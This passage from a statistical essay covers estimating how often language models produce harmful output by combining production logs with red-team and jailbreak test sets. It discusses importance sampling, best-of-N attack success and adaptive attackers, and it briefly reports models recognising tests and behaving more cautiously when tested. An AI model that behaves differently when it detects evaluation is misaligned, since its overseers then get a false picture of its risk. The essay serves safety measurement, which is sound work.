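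where v_g = W_g · r_g(1 − r_g) / [θ(1 − θ)]. This v_g is the part of the logs-only variance that comes from the unpredictability of responses within group g. It is 14% for ordinary prompts, 14% for sensitive ones and 68% for high-risk ones. Red-team cases make up two thirds of the labels on sensitive prompts and 95% of those on high-risk prompts, so the reduction is 74%. Sorting the 10 million prompts brings it to 78%.

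Qiu and colleagues point out that the gain is large when the outside source supplies most of the data for the inputs that matter and when the outcomes remain hard to predict once the input is known. Rare harm meets the second condition almost automatically. Even in the high-risk group, 19 of 20 responses are harmless, so knowing a prompt's group removes only about 4% of the variance.

For the same reason, unlabelled prompts add little. They reduce only the part of the variance that the groups explain, so sorting extra live prompts into groups can reduce the variance by at most that 4%, however many there are. They are mainly useful as a place for the developer to find high-risk prompts to label.

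### The same labels spent on live traffic

So far, the comparison has favoured the red-team set, because the combined estimate uses 4,000 more labels than the logs-only one, all of them where they reduce the variance most. A developer could get the same reduction from live traffic, since the 10 million sorted prompts include about 100,000 sensitive and 10,000 high-risk ones. Labelling 2,000 more of each changes the formula in the same way as the red-team cases did, and the variance is again 1.55. This estimate needs no transfer assumption, because every label comes from a real user's prompt.

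The developer does not even need the extra labels. Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to W_g · √(r_g(1 − r_g)), would divide the original 100,000 as follows: about 85,400 for ordinary prompts, 8,600 for sensitive ones and 6,000 for high-risk ones. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, states the resulting variance for known shares:

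variance = (Σ W_g · √(r_g(1 − r_g)))² / n

This variance is never larger than the variance under proportional allocation. Here it is 1.34, with 4,000 fewer labels than the combined estimate, which has a variance of 1.55.

| Labelled data | Variance | Standard error per 100,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 live, uniform | 7.0 | 2.6 | – |
| The same, plus 4,000 red-team | 1.55 | 1.2 | 78% |
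| The same, plus 4,000 live from the riskier groups | 1.55 | 1.2 | 78% |
| 100,000 live, Neyman allocation | 1.34 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 100,000 live and 4,000 red-team, best split | 1.29 | 1.1 | 82% |

Once the developer has divided the live labels well, adding the red-team cases lowers the variance by only 4%, from 1.34 to 1.29 (last row). With unlimited red-team cases, the developer could use all 100,000 live labels on ordinary prompts, and the variance would fall to 0.98. That is 27% below the best logs-only result, a much smaller reduction than the 86% measured against a uniform sample.

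The figure of 1.34 assumes that the developer knows each group's harm rate in advance, which is why *TS-Neyman* calls the rule an oracle allocation. But a rough split, with 80,000 labels for ordinary prompts and 10,000 for each of the two riskier groups, gives a variance of 1.37, which is almost as low. A developer who knows only that the two small groups are much riskier than the rest could choose such a split. The split requires a log with enough high-risk prompts and a classifier that can find them.

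Published tests of better sampling show smaller gains, though for a different quantity. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models answer benchmark questions correctly. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used that disagreement to decide how many labels each group received. Compared with uniform sampling, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. Weighting individual questions by the smaller model's uncertainty did not beat uniform sampling, because the weights became very large when that model was confident in an answer and the tested model was not.

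The gains are smaller there partly because wrong answers are not rare. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3 at a 10% rate and 0.5 at a 50% rate, so the groups should get fairly similar numbers of labels per question. In the three-group example, by contrast, the standard deviation for high-risk prompts is about 70 times that for ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues also deliberately kept their split close to proportional by adding a constant to each group's estimated standard deviation. Under their formula, no group can get more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another.

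Survey statisticians have reached a similar conclusion about second sources. Lohr reports that Hartley's two-frame design greatly improves precision when the incomplete frame is cheap to sample and covers much of the population. If the two frames cost about the same, or the overlap is small, the added complexity may outweigh the benefit. In the example, a red-team set overlaps with only 1.1% of live traffic, but that traffic accounts for 86% of the harm, so the traffic share understates how useful the overlap is for estimating rare harm. Cost matters more than overlap here. Writing new prompts just to improve the estimate makes little sense if equally good ones are already in the log. But developers already run red-team tests to find weaknesses, so reusing the labelled results costs almost nothing extra.

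Labelling ordinary traffic lets the developer measure the harm that an estimate from red-team cases alone would miss. Hartley made a similar argument when a discussant suggested comparing the two-frame survey with a sample of equal cost from the cheap, incomplete frame alone. He replied that leaving out part of the population could bias the result so badly as to make it useless, and that the two-frame survey was an economical way to measure and remove this bias. In the example, an estimate based only on the group shares and the 4,000 red-team cases would have a variance of 0.74 and would miss the 0.99 per 100,000 that ordinary prompts contribute. Its mean squared error would be 1.72, only slightly worse than the combined estimate's 1.55, but the developer could not know this without labelling ordinary responses. If ordinary prompts produced harm at 10 per 100,000 instead of 1, the same estimate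 would miss more than half of all harm.

### When live cases are scarce

Red-team data helps much more when the log is small. The next table uses the same three groups and 100,000 live labels but varies the number of live prompts available for sorting and labelling. The second column assumes the best possible split of the live labels. The third column adds 2,000 red-team cases to each of the riskier groups and divides the live labels again.

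| Live prompts available | Variance without red-team cases | Variance with red-team cases | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.0 | 1.80 | 74% |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 1.36 | 20% |
| 10 million | 1.34 | 1.29 | 4% |

If the logs contain 100,000 prompts, the developer has already labelled all of them, including the 100 or so high-risk ones, so only red-team cases can add information about that group. A million prompts include about 1,000 high-risk ones, fewer than the developer would label under the best split, so red-team cases still help. With 10 million prompts, they make little difference.

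Small logs are common even in large products, because developers often want separate figures for parts of their traffic. A language with 1% of 10 million prompts has only 100,000, which puts it in the first row of the table. Logs are also small for a single day of a smaller product or the first hours after a launch. Developers can use one red-team set for many such estimates. If the model stays the same from week to week, they can reuse the red-team rates and update only the group shares and the live labels. The weekly estimates then share the error in the red-team rates, and this error largely cancels out in comparisons between consecutive weeks with similar group shares.

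Privacy can also make live cases scarce. A company may allow software to count how many conversations fall into each group but forbid staff to read them. Human experts can still read red-team responses, and the company can send them to outside specialists, because they contain nothing written by a customer. The counts supply W_g, and the red-team responses supply r_g for the riskier groups. The rate for ordinary traffic must come from another source, such as users who have agreed to let people review their conversations.

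Before a release, the new model has no live responses. The developer can take the group shares from the previous model's logs and the rates for the riskier groups from red-team tests of the new model. It can estimate the rates for ordinary prompts by running the new model on logged ones, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic. If it has enough logged high-risk prompts, it can rerun those too, which again makes the red-team set less useful. This approach also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

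### Attacks that almost never appear in the logs

For very rare attacks, the second sum in the formula is the main problem. Suppose one prompt in 10 million uses an attack that produces harmful output half the time. Red-team tests can measure the attack's success rate as precisely as the developer likes. But the developer has to multiply the success rate by the attack's share of live traffic to get its contribution to the harm rate.

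In 10 million live prompts, the attack will appear once on average. There is a 37% chance that it does not appear at all, which makes its estimated contribution zero. There is a 26% chance that it appears at least twice, which makes the estimate at least double the true value. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 appearances, or a billion sorted prompts. A product with 10 million prompts a day would need 100 days to reach that number, and users' behaviour may change in that time. The classifier must also be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly matches one harmless prompt in a million to the attack, it will produce about ten false matches for every real one.

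According to the formula, if the developer labels the response every time the attack appears in the log, learning the success rate r exactly from red-team tests would reduce the variance by a fraction of about 1 − r. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the reduction is about 95%, since most appearances cause no harm and the few that do give an imprecise estimate of the rate. For an attack that works 95% of the time, the reduction is only about 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how often people try it.

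If the attack never appears in the log, the developer can only set an upper limit on its share of prompts. If it appears in none of 10 million random prompts, its share is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. If the red-team tests show that it works half the time, it adds at most 1.5 harmful responses per 10 million prompts. That is negligible in a total of 7 per 100,000 but could still matter if the harm is severe enough.

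### Gains in published studies

The published figures for such gains come from other fields, not from language models.

Li and Luedtke simulated nine data sources on patients whose treatment could change over time, and estimated the difference in outcome between always and never receiving it. One source fully matched the target population. The others matched it only in some respects, such as how the outcome depends on a patient's history. With the fully matching source alone, the variance of the estimate was 0.170. Adding some of the other usable sources reduced it to 0.154, and adding all of them reduced it to 0.137, which are about 10% and 20% below the variance with one source. The bias was negligible in all three cases, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% to 98% of the time.

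In this test, assumptions about the outcome reduced the variance more than additional data did. When Li and Luedtke assumed a linear model for the outcome, which was correct in the simulation, the variance fell to 0.101 with no additional sources and to 0.064 with all of them. A developer could also gain precision by assuming that harm rates vary smoothly with a risk score, but that assumption may be wrong.

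The two HIV vaccine trials mentioned earlier show how strongly the gain depends on which source is larger. The immune-response data covered 93 people from the Phambili trial and 979 from the STEP trial. When Li and Luedtke estimated how participants' characteristics related to one type of immune response in the Phambili population, adding the STEP data reduced the standard errors by about 22% to 40%, depending on the characteristic. When they added the Phambili data to estimates for the STEP population, most standard errors fell by 7% or less. The exception was the standard error of the coefficient for women, which fell by about a quarter because STEP alone had estimated that coefficient poorly.

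Even the larger gains were well short of what pooling would suggest. Increasing a sample from 93 people to 1,072 of the same kind would cut the standard error by about 70%. One likely reason is that the mix of ages, sexes and other characteristics in the Phambili population still had to be estimated from those 93 people alone, just as a developer must estimate the mix of live prompts from the logs.

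A developer may want to know the likely gain before paying for more data. *Is External Information Useful for Data Fusion?* (Dai, Shao and Chen, 2025) proposes measuring this gain by dividing the efficiency bound with the outside data by the bound without them. A ratio of 0.8 means that the outside data could reduce the variance by at most 20%, whatever method the analyst uses. The paper also shows how to estimate the ratio, with a confidence interval, from the data already in hand.

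One test of this used a US health survey with the blood pressure, age and body mass index of 6,550 people. The aim was to estimate average blood pressure and decide whether to collect age and body mass index, which are easier to obtain, for more people. These extra records would reduce the variance about 29% as much as the same number of new blood pressure readings, with a 95% interval of 21% to 33%. Using only the averages of the two characteristics would give 26%. In the three-group example, an extra live prompt that the developer sorts but does not label reduces the variance about 4% as much as a labelled one.

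Dai and colleagues advise treating the result as an upper limit on the gain if the outside data may be biased. The 78% in the example is also an upper limit because it depends on the transfer assumption.

A developer could estimate the gain from red-team cases in advance by putting figures from a first batch of live labels into the formula from Qiu and colleagues. But this forecast is very uncertain when harm is rare. The 100,000 live labels in the example include on average one harmful response to an ordinary prompt, and there is a 37% chance that they include none. In that case, the developer would calculate that ordinary prompts contribute no variance and that red-team data could remove almost all of it. The calculated standard error of the combined estimate would also be too low, at about 0.75 per 100,000 instead of 1.2. It is safer to use an upper confidence limit for the rate of harm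 on ordinary prompts in both calculations. If none of the 98,900 responses to ordinary prompts are harmful, that limit is about 3 per 100,000.

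## Sampling many responses to the same prompt

The calculations above treat all labelled responses as independent. Red-team tests often violate this assumption because testers run the same prompt many times, and the prompt's difficulty affects all of its responses. Repeated sampling can still help, since a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. It helps more when more of the variance comes from differences among responses to the same prompt than from differences between prompts.

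### Variance between prompts and between responses

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from live traffic and has the model respond J times to each. For prompt x, the share of harmful responses has mean q(x) and variance q(x)[1 − q(x)]/J. The prompts also differ in q(x), and this variation remains however often the model responds. Adding the two parts and dividing by n gives

variance = B/n + R/(nJ)

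where B is the variance of q(x) between prompts and R, the response noise, is the average of q(x)[1 − q(x)]. With J = 1, the terms add up to the familiar θ(1 − θ)/n.

Two imaginary models both have a harm rate of 10 per 100,000. Model A always produces harm on 1 prompt in 10,000, while Model B produces harm in 1% of its responses to 1 prompt in 100. Neither model produces harm on any other prompt.

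| Sample | Standard error per 100,000, model A | Standard error per 100,000, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 prompts, 1 response each | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 prompts, 10 responses each | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 prompts, unlimited responses | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 1 million prompts, 1 response each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra responses don't improve the estimate for model A, because ten responses to one prompt are either all harmful or all harmless. For model B, they work almost as well as extra prompts. They never work better, because for a fixed number of labels nJ, raising J increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. A developer with plenty of logged prompts should therefore label one response to each.

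The developer can find out whether a real model is more like model A or model B by rerunning the prompts that produced harm in a random sample. When harm is rare, the share of reruns that are harmful is close to ρ = B/(B + R), the fraction of the variance that lies between prompts. This share is 100% for model A and 1% for model B.

Repeated responses pay off when prompts are expensive. If one more prompt costs c times as much as generating and labelling one more response, the best number of responses per prompt is

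J = √(c · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

For prompts that experts write by hand, c might be 50. If ρ is 0.2, each prompt should then get about 14 responses.

The same ρ determines how much information a repetitive red-team set provides. In a prompt group, J responses to each of n prompts are as informative as nJ/[1 + (J − 1)ρ] responses to different prompts. Suppose the 2,000 high-risk red-team cases in the three-group example came from only 100 prompts, with 20 responses each, and ρ within the group is 0.2. They would be as informative as about 420 responses to different prompts, and the high-risk group would add at least 0.92 to the variance instead of 0.23.

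Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance in tests of correctness, not harm. When two models answered the same questions, response noise usually contributed more to the error in the measured difference between their scores than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a typical difference was about 6% when the models answered separate sets of questions, with one answer per question. Using the same questions and averaging over many answers to each reduced it to 1% or 2%. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor could likewise run both repeatedly on the same logged prompts. Which source of noise is larger depends on the sampling settings. On another programming test, response noise was larger than question noise when the models sampled more randomly, but smaller when they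 sampled less randomly.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates random variation, such as which item or wording the tester drew, from fixed choices, such as the scoring method. Averaging over more data reduces the random variation, but a fixed choice shifts every result in the same direction until the tester changes it.

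### Drawing responses from a second model

If q(x) is 1 in 10,000, even a thousand responses to the prompt will probably contain no harm. Importance sampling, which earlier sections applied to prompts, also works for responses. The developer draws them from a second model that produces harm more often and weights each by how much more or less likely it is under the deployed model. Let a(y) be the probability that the deployed model gives response y to the prompt, and b(y) the probability that the second model does. With k responses from the second model, the estimate is

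q̂(x) = (1/k) · Σ h_i · a(y_i)/b(y_i)

where h_i is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every harmful response that the deployed model can. A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it writes, so a developer can calculate both a(y) and b(y) exactly. The density ratio between live and red-team prompts, by contrast, has to be estimated.

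Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance / q(x)² = (1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the second model's responses that are harmful. D is zero if the second model makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor, and it grows as those factors become more uneven.

If all 500 responses come from the deployed model itself, r is 1 in 10,000 and D is zero. The standard error is then about 4.5 times q(x), which makes the estimate useless. If they come from the second model, and it produces harm half the time with D still zero, the standard error falls to 4.5% of q(x). If D is 10 instead, the standard error is about 20% of q(x).

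Keeping D small is difficult for long responses. The weight on a response is the product of one ratio per text fragment, so if each ratio is 5% too high, the weight for a response of 200 fragments is too high by a factor of about 17,000.

A large D can also go unnoticed. Suppose 90% of the deployed model's harmful responses to a prompt are of a kind the second model gives half the time, and the other 10% are of a kind it gives once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 responses from the second model has a 95% chance of missing the rarer kind. The estimate is then about 10% too low, and its standard error appears to be 4.5% when it is really about 45%. A single response of the rarer kind would roughly triple the estimate.

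Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small open models (two versions of Llama, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4). For each of the 313 harmful requests, they drew 1,000 responses from a second model and compared the resulting estimate with one based on 10,000 ordinary responses from the model under test. The two estimates agreed for most requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

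They also tried harmless but leading questions, 20 that invited flattery and 20 that invited made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer of the two faults.

The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison excluded requests whose reference sample contained none. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which a sample of this size could not confirm. The study also covers only single requests from fixed lists. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating harm over realistic everyday prompts as future work.

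Yang and colleagues checked their method on rarer but simpler events, such as whether a particular piece of text appears. They used two small models and more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the preparation of the second model. Individual estimates could still be imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 5% of estimates for events this rare were off by a factor of about 16 or more.

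An independent comparison, *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected a billion responses from a small Qwen model and tested how closely various second models reproduced its rare behaviours. No method reproduced them faithfully with little computation. The most faithful methods first needed many real examples of the behaviour, which take a lot of ordinary sampling to find. Second models that were closer to the original gave more accurate probability estimates, and all methods did worse on two more complicated behaviours in longer responses.

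In a May 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri reported a larger reduction in rollouts (sampled responses) than Angell and colleagues. Pernice and Aranguri measure how often models in a series, ranging from a less safe variant to the original, comply with a request. Where compliance is below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line along the series, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's rate.

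The 30-fold figure measures how well the method ranks prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many rollouts. But a method can rank prompts perfectly and still put every probability ten times too high, which would make the resulting harm rate ten times too high as well. The straight line was observed on one model, and if it bends near the original model, more rollouts will not remove the error. Importance sampling did worse in their test, but they sampled directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues first searched for a second model that would give low-variance estimates.

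### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Extreme-value forecasting uses per-prompt probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger collection. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the harm probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which they write as Q(n). They find that its logarithm approximately follows a power law:

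−log Q(n) = C · n^(−γ)

They estimate the constants C and γ from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then extend the curve to larger n.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 1 in 10⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has been multiplied by 0.75, from 8 to 6. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by 0.75 again, giving 4.5 and then about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 prompts should have a harm probability of about 1 in 2,400, even though no test prompt had a probability near that high.

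Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer because it is quick to calculate. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method. Other forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

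These forecasts answer a different question from the harm rate. Besides the worst prompt, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of N queries produces the harmful output. For randomly drawn queries with one response each, that chance is

1 − (1 − θ)^N

With 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful output is above 99.9% whether the harm rate is 7 or 14 per 100,000, so it cannot distinguish a model from one that is twice as harmful. The worst prompt is also a poor guide, because it adds almost nothing to the harm rate if users hardly ever send it. The chance of at least one harmful output may still be the figure that matters for a catastrophic failure, where a single case is unacceptable.

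*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), forecasts how many harmful requests a model will answer if an attacker can try each one up to N times. The method assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate for 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

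In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4. A single try succeeds 9% of the time on average, but about 89% of requests succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Only the 9% average is relevant to a combined estimate. The fitted curve gives this average as α/(α + β) and ρ as 1/(α + β + 1), which is about 0.19 here.

Both forecasts depend on where the prompts come from. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to the chosen set of requests and may change with a different set. A forecast from a red-team set therefore predicts how the model would respond to more prompts from the same testers, not to prompts from users.

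### Rare behaviour in black-box models

Outside testers often see only a model's responses, without the probabilities that importance sampling needs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare probabilities under this restriction. The method they use, RareTrap, generates random prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the 10% that produced the most extreme responses, and searches for similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. It repeats the selection and search until at least 10% of the current responses reach the target level. The estimate is that final share, multiplied by 0.1 for each earlier round of selection.

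For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method estimated a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that a response would be at least 20,000 text fragments long. It used 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling of the same number would have produced only about one that long. The method needs a graded measure such as length, because you can't tell from a yes-or-no label for harm which harmless responses came close to being harmful.

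Here the randomness comes mainly from the prompts. Eshra and colleagues defined their prompt distribution with a small language model, and replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They caution that their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### What per-prompt probabilities add to a combined estimate

Averaging precise estimates of q(x) over random live prompts removes the response noise and leaves a variance of B/n. In the imaginary model with 0.05% risky traffic, response noise makes up about 95% of the variance if prompts within each group are alike. With 200,000 live prompts, knowing every q(x) exactly would cut the standard error from 2.2 to 0.5 per 100,000. But sampling 500 responses to each prompt would require generating and judging 100 million responses. Sampling one response to each of 100 million new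 live prompts instead would give a standard error of 0.1 per 100,000.

Repeated sampling is more useful for kinds of prompt that are scarce in the logs. In the three-group example, the developer has labelled responses to only 100 high-risk live prompts, which contribute 4.75 to the variance. Running each prompt 20 times would lower that contribution to about 1.1 if ρ is 0.2, and even unlimited responses would leave 0.95. Adding 2,000 different red-team prompts instead would lower it to 0.23, but only if the transfer assumption holds, whereas rerunning live prompts requires only a test setup that matches the live product.

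Precise probabilities for red-team prompts can improve the harm model in the one-step estimator, since a figure such as 3% provides more training information than a single yes or no. They also reveal groups that are too broad, because q(x) varies widely within such groups.

However, sampling more responses cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of prompts. Suppose a group has two kinds of prompt, and the developer knows that one produces harm exactly 20% of the time and the other exactly 1%. A red-team set with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 10.5%. If only a tenth of the group's live prompts are the riskier kind, the live rate is 2.9%. More responses to each red-team prompt would still give 10.5%, so the developer has to get the proportions from the logs.

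## Bias from the way each source was built

A red-team set contains too many prompts that elicit harmful output because its builders look for them. Production logs are incomplete because of privacy rules and technical limits. Both problems bias a combined estimate, and its standard error doesn't account for either one.

### Prompts kept because they worked

Testers usually make many attempts and keep the successful ones. A developer might, for example, build a red-team set by keeping every high-risk live prompt whose first response was harmful. OpenAI selected its challenging prompts in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe them as production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave.

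The recorded success rate of the kept prompts is 100% by construction, so the developer has to run them again. But the rerun is biased too, because a prompt with harm probability q(x) had a chance q(x) of getting into the set. If the same model answers again, the expected share of harmful responses is

s = r + ρ(1 − r)

Here r is the group's live harm rate and ρ is the share of the variance between prompts, defined as in the previous section but calculated within this group. If r is 5% and ρ is 0.2, the rerun gives a harm rate of 24%, nearly five times the live rate. With r still at 5%, a ρ of only 0.053 would make the rerun rate twice the live rate.

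The rerun rate also depends on how many times testers tried each prompt. A prompt that works with probability p on each try works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out how fast this grows as p moves away from zero. For example, 1,000 candidate prompts might include 100 that work half the time and 900 that work 1% of the time. Testers who try each prompt once and keep the successes end up with about 59 prompts, and a single rerun succeeds on 43% of them. Testers who allow up to 50 tries keep about 455 prompts, mostly from the 1% group, and a single rerun succeeds on only 12% of them. The average success rate for all 1,000 candidates is 5.9%, which need not match the rate in live traffic either.

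Often the prompts succeeded on an earlier model. The expected rate on the new model is then

s = r_new + C / r_old

where r_old and r_new are the two models' live harm rates in the group and C is the covariance between their harm probabilities across its live prompts. If both models fail on the same prompts, the bias is as large as before. If their failures are unrelated, C is zero and so is the bias. If training has fixed the known failures and left others in place, C can be negative, and the red-team set will understate the new model's harm rate.

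Jailbreak test results depend on which models the attackers were targeting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold. OpenAI attributes the higher refusal rate to new training methods, but it also says the lower rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the attacker models were trying to get past earlier GPT models. If the prompts were chosen because they beat older models, part of the gap would appear even without the new training. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which helps check whether Astra had merely learned one attacker's habits, but not whether users behave like either attacker.

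Rates on old prompts can also rise from one model to the next. In the benchmark of challenging prompts that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, the share of unsafe responses on hate fell from 19% for GPT-5.1 to about 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share on gore rose from 20% to 29%. A developer who reuses one model's red-team rate for the next could therefore overestimate or underestimate the new model's rate.

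If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the red-team rate will be too low. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues showed it and mistook only about 5% of live conversations for tests. The challenging prompts were not among those tests. They come from real users, so they might be harder to recognise.

### Attackers that respond to the model

Some attackers change their approach after each answer, as in one test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted the model as successful in that test only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, but a combined estimate needs the harm rate per response.

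Going back to single responses does not remove the problem, because the attacker's prompts depend on the model. An attacker will write more elaborate prompts for a model that refuses direct requests than for a weaker model, which may comply at the first attempt. The same attacker therefore produces different red-team sets for the two models. Density ratios estimated for one set do not apply to the other, and a change in the red-team rate reflects changes in both the model and the prompts.

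The rule for when an attacker stops can also bias the estimate. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker stops after the first success or after 20 attempts. Over many such runs, dividing total successes by total attempts correctly gives about 5%. But if the developer averages the success rates of the individual runs, the result is about 15%, because short runs with an early success count as much as long runs of failures. The error is worse if the attacker saves only the final, successful exchange. Production logs, by contrast, keep a persistent user's failed attempts as harmless responses.

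### Near-copies of the same attack

Once testers find a trick that works, they vary it, for example by changing the requested substance or the fictional setting while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. The variants tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

Survey statisticians describe this loss by the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. For prompts in families of b near-copies each, it is

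design effect = 1 + (b − 1) · ρ

This is the earlier correction for repeated responses to one prompt, except that ρ is now the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 2,000 prompts consist of 50 families of 40, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 12.7 and the prompts give about as much information as 157 independent ones.

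When families differ in size, b should be the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of prompts. The simple average family size can be much too small. If 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts use one trick and the other 1,000 are all unrelated, the average family has only two members, but the correct b is about 500. With that b, the formula gives an effective sample size of 13, because half the estimate depends on whether a single trick works. Keeping only one prompt from the large family would leave 1,001 unrelated prompts, which would give a far larger effective sample size than the original 2,000.

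In the three-group example, the 2,000 red-team cases in the high-risk group reduced that group's contribution to the variance from 4.75 to 0.23. If those cases came from the 50 families above and the developer still gave every label equal weight, the contribution would be 2.75. The total variance would then be 4.1 instead of the reported 1.55, even if the transfer assumption held on average. Lohr points out that a convenience sample may contain several responses from the same person, and that analysts must remove these duplicates before combining the sample with another source. Exact copies are easy to find, but removing near-copies requires deciding how similar two prompts must be to count as one.

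Removing copies also reduces bias. Testers make more variants of tricks that worked than of tricks that failed, so counting every variant gives successful tricks extra weight.

### What production logs leave out

The logs are also a selected sample. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series and excluded several kinds of traffic. They give no figures for the effect of each exclusion, so the effects below are only plausible guesses.

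| Excluded traffic | How it could differ |
|---|---|
| Users who do not allow their data to improve models | Could go either way. Some may be hiding misuse, while others are professionals with confidential but harmless work. |
| Temporary Chats | Probably a higher rate, if people use them for requests they do not want on record. |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Probably a lower rate, since employees use it for work and their employer may be able to see what they do. |
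| API traffic, from outside software that calls the model | Could go either way. It includes routine bulk processing, but also products with weak instructions and automated attacks. One customer can send enough requests to move the average. |
| Codex, the coding product | Probably less hate and sexual content, but more opportunities for harmful code or destructive actions. |
| Conversations with file attachments | Could go either way. Most files are probably ordinary documents, but a file can also carry a disallowed image or hidden instructions. |
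| OpenAI employees | Probably a higher rate, if staff test the model's limits. Leaving them out makes the sample more like ordinary use. |

For its GPT-5.6 Sol forecast, OpenAI likewise sampled only from users who allow their data to be used, and left out conversations that combine text with other media.

Excluding traffic from the logs doesn't matter if the developer wants only the harm rate of the included traffic. It does matter for a claim about the whole product, and red-team data cannot correct the problem. The developer uses the logs to estimate each prompt group's share of traffic, W_g, and an exclusion can distort that share even if the group's harm rate is the same everywhere. Suppose 30% of all traffic is excluded, and high-risk prompts make up 0.1% of the included part but 0.3% of the excluded part. Their share of all traffic is then 0.16%. At a harm rate of 5%, they add 8 harmful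 responses per 100,000, but the developer will calculate 5, even if red-team tests have measured the 5% rate precisely.

The two sources can err in opposite directions, with the logs missing some risky traffic and the red-team set exaggerating how often the rest produces harm. These errors may partly cancel, but a developer cannot count on it. Lohr notes that if the biases run in the same direction, using both sources can reinforce them. Comparing the sources where they overlap might not reveal a bias they share.

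### Meng's identity for a non-random sample

A large log can seem too big to be far wrong. Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why size gives so little protection. For any sample of n cases from a population of N, chosen in any way at all,

sample average − population average = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is n/N, the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the outcome's standard deviation in the population. This ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the outcome. The identity is exact however the sample arose, as long as the recorded values are correct.

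Simple random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N, which is tiny for a large population. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a simple random sample gives, to a close approximation,

effective sample size = [f/(1 − f)] / ρ²

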